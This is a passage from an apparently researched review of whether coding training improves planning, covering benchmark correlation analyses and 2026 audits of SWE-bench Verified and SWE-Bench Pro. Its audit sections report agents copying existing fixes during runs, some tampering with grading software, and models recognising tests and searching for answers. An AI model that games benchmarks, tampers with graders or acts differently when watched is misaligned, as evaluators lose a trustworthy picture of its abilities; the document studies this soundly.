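where q is the original model's probability for each possible next word and p is the trained model's. If the original chose equally between two words, a shift to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90–10 gives 0.37. Huan and colleagues found divergences of about this size. On instruction-following tasks, the figure was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after one version of imitation. On mathematics the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

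*RL's Razor* (2025) examines why this happens. Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary imitation in that the model learns from its own attempts and also learns from failures. The researchers tested each feature without the other. Learning from its own attempts kept the model close to the original even without failures, while adding failures to off-policy training did not. The further a model had moved from the original, the more it had forgotten. The attempts may also need to be recent. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models that imitated answers they had generated before training still lost more of their other skills than models trained by reinforcement learning.

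This helps explain why imitating bug fixes from R2E-Gym halved a model's score on test-writing tasks. But on-policy training does not guarantee transfer. Liu and colleagues used it throughout their main experiments, and their models still got worse at other tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered scores in other domains, and that these scores fell further as training continued.

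Off-policy training is not always harmful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that imitation caused much less forgetting when the student and teacher came from the same model family. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement learning when the data are suitable and plentiful. Surge AI's office model began by imitating another developer's model and still improved at coding.

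### Why one study found gains and another losses

Surge AI's office experiment and the study by Liu and colleagues got opposite results, and at least five differences between them could explain why. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what would happen if a developer trained a leading model on coding alone.

| Difference | Office experiment | Four environments | Prediction for coding-only training |
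|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion in use at a time | 8 billion | Other skills improve, because the model is large |
| Task variety | 27 categories of work | One environment per model | Varied coding work helps other tasks, but bug fixing alone does not |
| Length of reinforcement learning | About 2,900 attempts | About 19,200 attempts | Other skills improve at first, then decline |
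| Adapter size | Small adapter | No adapter described | Other skills suffer more if the developer updates the whole model |
| Starting checkpoint | A released general model | A model recently taught some of the test tasks | Well-established skills survive, but recent or neglected ones suffer |

Model size is probably not the main reason for the limited transfer. Xi and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and their scores in environments they had not trained in rose by about 3 points on average. DeepSeek's model was far larger, and training it on code and search did not substantially improve its performance on other agent tasks.

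Training length has more support. Surge AI's model went through its 363 tasks once, and its performance got worse when the researchers continued for a second and third pass. Hu and colleagues' results suggest the same effect. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of Sokoban training, their model's SciWorld score fell further, from 13.0% to 9.7%, but its WebShop score rose from 34.0% to 36.9%. A leading developer has far more coding tasks than Surge AI used and might avoid a similar decline by rarely repeating them.

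The adapter's effect is harder to judge because neither Surge AI nor Mehta and colleagues varied the adapter's size. Surge AI used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of the size Surge AI used has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Mehta and colleagues chose LoRA partly because earlier research had found that it causes less forgetting.

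The best evidence that the starting checkpoint matters comes from two environments that Liu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both used. After training on ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues' Llama model fell from 38.3% to 30.5% on WebShop, while Xi and colleagues' two Qwen models rose from 15.3% to 21.9% and from 28.6% to 34.3%. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama model had recently been taught to use WebShop, and that new skill may have been easy to lose.

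Another possible explanation is that some environments give the agent a list of allowed actions. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, the agent receives this list at every step. After training there, the larger Qwen model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. In ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues also gave their agent a list but Xi and colleagues did not, which could be why ALFWorld practice did harm only in Liu and colleagues' study. A coding agent writes its own commands, so coding practice should not create this dependence.

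Task variety seems at least as important. A shortcut that works with one spreadsheet tool earns little reward when the next task uses a calendar, but the habit of rereading the requirements helps with both. Xi and colleagues found that training on all five of their environments together gave good results in all five. This shows that a model can learn several skills at once, but not that it will do well in a sixth environment. Surge AI did not train a model on only one category of office work, so its experiment can't show how much the variety contributed. If variety is the main cause, a developer who wants better launch plans would gain more from adding a few hundred office tasks than from adding more repositories.

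## Correlations between benchmark scores across models

The training experiments described so far are few, and many used small models. Published benchmark scores cover hundreds of models, including the leading ones. If models that are good at fixing code are also good at tasks that need planning, the two skills may depend on the same ability. But scores can also rise together for other reasons, and a table of scores doesn't show which.

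### How to analyse a table of scores

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The simplest analysis takes two columns at a time and asks whether the models come in the same order in both. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, then, without ties,

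ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks rank models identically, −1 when the rankings are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on a coding benchmark and B, A, C, E, D on a planning benchmark. Four models differ by one place between the rankings, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

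Principal component analysis looks at all the columns together. It finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, called the first component, and then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variance, or overall spread:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

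If every pair of 12 benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 82% of the variance in standardised scores. A dominant first component therefore adds little evidence beyond the strong correlations themselves.

Factor analysis assumes that the scores have hidden causes, called factors. It splits each score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes luck. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often repeat the calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the factors larger than the random ones.

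Psychologists have used these methods on people for more than a century. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that psychologists still disagree about whether this general factor is a real mental capacity or just a useful summary. The same doubt applies to a general factor in language models' benchmark scores.

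### Epoch AI's two components

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' scores on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method mention 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, probably by mistake.) A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does. However, some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.8 or higher about 7% of the time.

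Epoch also ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI found that the first component held about half the variance. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. These are some of the main weights:

| First component | Weight | Second component | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.30 | The Agent Company (office tasks) | 0.42 |
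| Aider polyglot (editing code) | 0.29 | OSUniverse (using a computer) | 0.37 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.28 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.35 |
| Balrog (games) | 0.27 | Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a game) | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 0.23 | FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | −0.26 |
| GSO-Bench (making code faster) | 0.22 | VPCT (visual puzzles) | −0.28 |
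| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 0.19 | VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |

The weights in the first component are all positive and fairly similar, so it works like an average of the scores. Epoch estimated many missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

A model scores high on the second component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than its overall level would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch therefore called the component "Claudiness". Leading models have changed a lot since that analysis, so the pattern may no longer hold.

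Epoch describes Anthropic, which makes Claude, as having concentrated on agentic coding, yet the largest positive weights are on office tasks, computer use and a factory game. One would expect this pattern if coding practice helped with other agent work but not with mathematics, but also if Anthropic had trained its models directly on office and computer tasks.

### The deep and contingent readings

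Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. On the "deep" reading, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising that ability improves the model at all of them. On the "contingent" reading, the abilities are separate, and the scores correlate because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on each one.

Coding and planning scores could correlate across models whether or not coding practice improves planning. In a hypothetical case with four developers, practising either skill does nothing for the other, and each unit of effort adds 10 points to the score for the skill that the model practises.

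| Developer | Effort on coding | Effort on planning | Coding score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Across A, B and C, the ordinary correlation between the two scores is 1, although no skill has transferred. Including D, which practised only coding, lowers it to 0.13. Scores from developers that spread their effort evenly therefore provide almost no evidence about transfer, but those from specialised developers can provide a lot.

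Epoch treats Claude's unexceptional results in advanced mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent reading. It sees stronger evidence in developers' spending on training environments for particular industries, because that spending would be harder to explain if improving one ability improved them all. But developers might buy these environments even if the training carries over well to other work.

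One possible test is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, which models have not trained for, and see whether scores on it still correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Researchers also tend to notice a new benchmark when the leading models do badly on it, which biases which benchmarks get studied.

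*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) takes a similar approach, using tests that psychologists give to patients. Models' scores on these tests correlated positively with their scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts, but also varied greatly with the format. In one test, a model looks for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid reopening boxes it has already ruled out, which requires tracking state, a part of planning. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on a hard version that showed the boxes as pictures, and 0.99 when the pictures came with a description in words. GPT-5 could evidently track the boxes but had trouble doing so from pictures alone, so a high general score did not guarantee that it could use this ability in every setting.

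### Release date as a common cause

Newer models are usually better at almost everything, and this alone can make two benchmarks correlate. Epoch warns about this effect in its own data. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that coding scores and planning scores have a correlation of 0.8, and that each has a correlation of 0.7 with release date. If date were the only link between them, their correlation would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The partial correlation removes the effect of date:

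(0.8 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.61.

About three-quarters of the original correlation between coding and planning scores remains when each model's scores are measured by how far they lie above or below the usual scores for its date.

Release date alone can still produce a large general factor. If 12 benchmarks were correlated only through release date, and every pairwise correlation were 0.49, the first principal component would explain 53% of the variance, about as much as in Epoch's analysis.

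Krakauer made this kind of adjustment for 19 models with scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. Removing its effect lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and the remaining correlations were all positive, with an average of 0.71. Release date therefore does not fully explain the correlations between scores, at least on these older, single-answer tests.

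Coding and planning scores may correlate across models for reasons other than a shared ability that coding practice could improve. Two models released in the same month can differ in size, training data and how long they reason before answering, and any of these could affect both scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large public collection of scores and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size.

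Krakauer points out that laboratories also optimise for many benchmarks at once, whereas people who take a psychologist's tests have rarely trained for all of them. A rich developer might buy training tasks in coding, office work and mathematics in the same year. Its model would beat others released around the same time at all three, and the partial correlation would be high even if training in one field had not helped another.

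Adjusting for date can also remove part of the real effect. If developers have steadily given models more coding practice, and that practice has improved planning, then some of the improvement will correlate with date. The adjustment removes it along with everything else that changed over the same period.

### One factor or several

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most thorough recent analysis. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard's operator runs every model itself, in the same way, so differences between developers' testing methods do not affect the results. The data cover 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, but the main tests use only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

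Four of the twelve are what Zhu calls economic benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work:

- GDPval, in which judges compare the models' work on professional tasks
- Terminal-Bench 2.1
- τ²-bench
- τ³-Banking, a set of banking tasks with many steps.

The other benchmarks cover tasks such as answering science questions, writing research code, solving physics problems, working with long documents and following instructions. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, and used two tests to check whether the economic benchmarks measure anything distinct.

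Zhu used a structural test to estimate how many factors were needed to explain the scores. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. When Zhu compared the components with those from random data, only the first was large enough to keep, even after adjusting for release date. The economic benchmarks therefore did not form a separate factor.

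In the predictive test, Zhu checked whether several factors predict scores better than one number does. He hid one economic benchmark at a time and summarised each model's other eleven scores as either a plain average or three factors. He then used each summary to predict the hidden score for models he had left out of the fitting. With linear prediction models, the average accounted for 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors for 80.8%, a small improvement that was unlikely to be due to chance.

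The two results are compatible because the tests use different criteria. To count as a factor in the structural test, the second component had to be larger than 1.57, a size that random data rarely exceeded. It measured 0.91, about 8% of the total variance. A component that small can still contain useful information, and using three factors reduced the unexplained variance from about 23% to 19%.

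The predictive result has two limits. The plain average did better than the three factors with methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted these data less well. Under linear models, using several factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information is not specific to economic work.

The numbers in the release-date example also seem realistic, given Zhu's data. A straight-line trend in release date accounted for 47.7% of the variance in the main factor, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. Zhu also measured how adjusting for date changed the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. This used a three-factor version of the analysis, because a single factor's share is always 100%. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the true change could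 be anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

The three-factor version contains one pattern that bears directly on coding and planning. After the adjustment for date, these were the weights of some of the benchmarks on the three factors:

| Benchmark | Agent-work factor | Knowledge factor | Hard-reasoning factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
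| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| SciCode (research programming) | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Scores on terminal work group with scores on professional tasks and banking, while scores on research programming group with those on science questions. The grouping seems to depend more on whether a task involves acting over many steps than on whether it involves code. That would fit the general-agent hypothesis, but the same developers may have trained on both terminal and office tasks. The pattern is tentative because the structural test did not support three factors and the estimates are imprecise.

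The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models across benchmarks on a single scale. A four-axis extension of it shows a similar pattern. It puts SWE-Bench Pro on the same axis as the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, and separates both from science questions and abstract puzzles. But only about 6% of the table of scores is filled in, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family is probably better than the last.

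### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on short tests often don't predict how well a model works as an agent, although they should if one ability drove everything. It compared the short-test scores of base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training, with the finished models' scores on agent benchmarks. Six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Across five short tests and four agent benchmarks, most of the correlations were weak and negative.

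These results overstate the disagreement. Qin and colleagues compared at most 12 models, and most of the models' scores on the knowledge and mathematics tests lay between 80 and 90. When scores are that close, small errors can reverse the models' order. The finished models had also gone through different later training, which the short tests could not reflect. A few models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, did well on both coding and customer service, so the agent benchmarks seem to have something in common.

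Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, compared ten base models' scores on different tests with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlations ranged from 0.83 for RepoBench, in which a model completes code using other files in the repository, to −0.39 for HumanEval, which asks for short functions. With ten models, −0.39 could easily be chance, but 0.83 is hard to explain that way.

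For a closer test, Yu and colleagues then replayed successful trajectories from stronger agents, running the program's tests after every edit to find the first edit that made them pass. They measured how likely each base model was to produce that edit, given everything before it. On trajectories from DeepSWE, these likelihoods ranked the base models in almost the same order as the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores, with a correlation of 0.96.

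This result somewhat supports the common-cause hypothesis. If later training leaves the order of the models almost unchanged, most of the difference between their coding scores was probably already there in the base models. Any planning ability that goes with a high coding score could also come from the base models. However, Qin and colleagues note that developers increasingly include agent data in pretraining, so the base models may already have had some coding practice.

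Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, got much better predictions from short questions by choosing them individually. For each of four agent benchmarks, they picked 100 questions from a pool of nearly 60,000. They then predicted each of 14 models' scores from the pattern in the other 13. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.81 and was lowest, at 0.67, for SWE-bench Verified.

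The questions that best predicted SWE-bench Verified scores came largely from tests of visual puzzles and web pages, although the benchmark itself consists of text. Song and colleagues suggest that most of the models could already answer ordinary coding and planning questions, so these no longer separated strong models from weak ones. Practice at visual puzzles is unlikely to teach a model to fix software bugs, so a test can predict coding ability without being a good way to train it. High coding scores could likewise predict good planning even if coding practice did not improve planning.

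Model rankings may not carry over even from one set of coding tasks to another. The 2026 position paper *Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* reports that rankings on standard coding benchmarks often did not hold on a new set of Django tasks.

### The effect of raising one score

A simple factor model makes clear what correlations leave out. Suppose that a model's scores have the form

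coding = a × G + C

planning = b × G + P,

where G is general ability, C is skill specific to the coding benchmark, and P is skill specific to the planning benchmark. If all the scores and abilities are on a standard scale and G, C and P are unrelated to one another, the correlation between the two benchmarks is a × b. When a and b are both 0.9, it is 0.81.

Now a developer trains the model on coding tasks and raises its coding score by an amount D. Some fraction f of this gain comes from higher general ability, and the rest comes from C. The planning score then rises by

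f × D × (b / a).

Planning improves as much as coding if f is 1 and not at all if f is 0. The correlation of 0.81 between the benchmarks before the training depends on a and b but not on f, so it can't be used to estimate f. That requires training a model and measuring how much both scores change. When Cao and colleagues trained a model on bug fixing, its score rose by 15.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.2 on WebArena. If points on the two benchmarks are comparable and a equals b, then f is about 0.08, though the whole WebArena gain could be due to chance.

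Correlations are more useful for spotting exceptions. Epoch AI calculates a software engineering version of its index on the same scale as the general one. A model that scored 160 for software and 155 overall would be as good at the software benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. If the software score were much higher than the general score after coding training, that would suggest that much of the gain had stayed in coding. It would not show whether the model had become a better programmer or had only been tuned to the benchmarks, and Epoch warns that such tuning can inflate its estimates. If there were no gap, the result would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have trained the model on other tasks too.

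## Audits of coding benchmarks

Auditors examine the tasks, tests and trajectories to find out how models achieve their coding scores. In 2026, audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found faulty tests and fixes that models had memorised or copied.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the tasks.

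OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one particular implementation. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the last 7 had other faults.

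One example comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a helper function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A programmer who solves the problem correctly but gives the helper another name will fail the tests.

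OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. Anthropic reports 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82.

OpenAI had noticed something similar in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a new option called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact, found in Django's release notes, that Django had added such an option in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might remember that too, but doing so takes no planning.

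OpenAI searched more widely for remembered answers by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to try different questions. After each turn, another model rated how much new detail about the task the answer contained. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

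All three models could reproduce the gold patch or the exact problem text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, named the file and method that a fix had changed in the Astropy library and quoted a comment from the code verbatim. OpenAI published such examples but not the share of tasks each model remembered. Recall under persistent questioning also does not prove that a model relies on memory when it solves the task, although the "edit_only" case shows that this can happen.

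When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had produced a complete gold patch.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement and named no replacement. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

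An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each of these by running tests and inspecting the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true number could be higher.

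OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests insist on details of the code that the instructions don't specify.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Low-coverage tests don't fully check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space while its hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

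If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones, and all of them, would score 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least 10.3 points, or about 75 tasks, from broken ones. If the model solved only 90% of the sound tasks, 17.3 points would come from broken ones.

Some of those passes are unsurprising, because low-coverage tests are easy to pass. The other three kinds of fault make a task harder, so passes on those tasks are more surprising. Assuming that the model passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests gives the minimum number of these more surprising passes.

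| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Broken mainly because of low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Broken in other ways | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Least that broken tasks contribute to a score of 80.3% | 7.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Least that tasks broken in other ways contribute | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |

The two reviews differ mostly on low-coverage tests. By either review's count, the model passed at least 26 tasks whose tests the reviewers thought would reject a reasonable solution.

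Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, later checked all 731 tasks and repaired or discarded 480 (66%), though about half of these had faults, often minor, in the grading software or the computer environment. In 156 tasks (21%), the tests demanded something that the instructions left out or contradicted. In another 34 (5%), the tests were insufficient. These figures are close to those from OpenAI's agents.

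### How a model can pass a broken task

A model can pass a task with unstated requirements without having seen the solution before. The surrounding code may follow a convention that suggests the missing detail, or the detail may be the choice that most programmers would make. The reviewers may also have called a task broken when a careful reading of the repository would reveal the requirement. A model that attempts hundreds of tasks will also sometimes guess correctly.

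Other explanations cast more doubt on the result. The fix may have been in the model's training data, or the agent may have found it online during the run. Training on material that resembles the benchmark may also have taught the model what hidden tests usually require.

Low-coverage tests cause a different problem. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, which adds a cache, the tests cover only error handling. According to Dan and colleagues, code that never stores or retrieves anything can pass. Such tests do not detect an agent that forgets half of the requirements, the weakness Mehta and colleagues found in their model before training.

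In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that the 30 best agents had written and the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Stronger tests can also check for requirements that the task doesn't state, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

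Faulty tasks can also make agents look less capable than they are. One SWE-Bench Pro task asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires "Sample", but agents following the original instructions reported "Sample.app". None of the agents Dan and colleagues tried could pass. When the researchers added one sentence stating the missing rule, all five systems they tested solved the task, so the earlier failures were due to incomplete instructions rather than poor planning.

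### Tests of memory

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how much models rely on memory in SWE-bench Verified. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 only the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. This should be very difficult for a model that can't see the repository or even a list of its files. They repeated the test on two other collections of issues from popular Python projects, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench.

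| Issues | Claude 3.5 named every changed file | Claude 3.5 named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% |

Claude 3.7's results were similar. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's tasks were probably in the training data. But the gap is much smaller when the model has to name only one correct file, which would be expected if fixes in the other collections change more files. When it also received a list of the repository's files, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 87.2% of the January SWE-rebench issues and 83.6% of the SWE-bench Verified issues.

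*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier study of the same kind. Engineers selected the issues in SWE-bench Verified for clarity, so a model may find the right file because the issue is well written. The paper distinguishes between solutions that were available for training and solutions that an agent could reach during a run. It applies its method to a group of leaderboards and finds many opportunities for contamination but fewer confirmed cases.

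Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoided the problem of comparing different issues by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing how it worked. The bug and the tests stayed the same, so an agent that relied only on reasoning should have done about as well as before.

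Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for the three models tested on the full benchmark. A fourth model fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the issue made little difference.

The disguise could have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks written after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, and the pass rate stayed at 17.3%. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. The same model had lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified. An equal proportional loss on the newer tasks would have been only 4 or 5 tasks, and chance variation could have masked a difference that small.

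Agents spent more than 80% of their extra actions in the disguised repositories finding and understanding the relevant code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the familiar repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. A familiar repository therefore tests less of an agent's ability to explore and keep track of what it has found.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash still solved 66.8% of the disguised tasks, compared with 72.8% of the originals, though it took about twice as many actions. Not every public benchmark shows signs of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* compared agents' successful patches with the original human ones and found too little similarity for word-for-word recall.

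### Copying the fix during a run

SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks come from bugs and feature requests that programmers have already dealt with, so an agent may be able to look up a solution it doesn't remember. The solution is often on the web, and in some versions of the benchmark it was also in the repository's history. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from that history.

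Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports on tests at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An AI auditor read all 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, run at its highest reasoning setting. It judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the stored history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

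These figures also show that a model may copy a fix it could have written itself. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes were copied, those passes contributed about 55 points to its score of 87.1%. Blocking the copying lowered the score by only 14.1 points. Assuming that the other passes were unaffected, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks without copying.

Dan and colleagues also found that, in their original set-up, a leading model had copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the website that hosted the fixes, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The model may have copied because it was quicker, and a programmer at work would often be right to do the same. But passing a task by copying is not evidence of planning, and copying would not help a model plan this company's kettle launch, because no correct plan for it has been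 published.

The rate of copying varies with the model and the set-up. With the network open, only 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 on the revised benchmark contacted code-hosting sites. Jain notes that agents copied more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Dan and colleagues also caught a few agents tampering with the grading software, so they now grade each patch on a fresh copy of the system.

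Some models seem to look for existing answers when they recognise that the task is a test. Snorkel (2026) found signs of such recognition on 50 tasks from its Senior SWE-Bench, in 49.0% of runs by Claude Fable 5, 16.7% by Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% by GPT-5.5. The runs with these signs tended to include searches for an existing solution. A benchmark run may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves in ordinary work.

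### What remains of the gains

The most useful audits for judging progress compare two models after removing suspect results. Anthropic did this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. An AI auditor compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. A second program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.

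At its main setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The last column shows the smallest lead that could remain after filtering.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Lead in points | Smallest lead after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
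| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and its internal benchmarks showed similar gains. But it was judging its own models, and the filter can detect only memorisation that is visible in the patch. It could miss a model that remembers which file to change, or the name that a hidden test expects, and writes the rest in its own way. The filter also does not remove tasks with faulty tests. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, refers back to this analysis instead of giving a new one.

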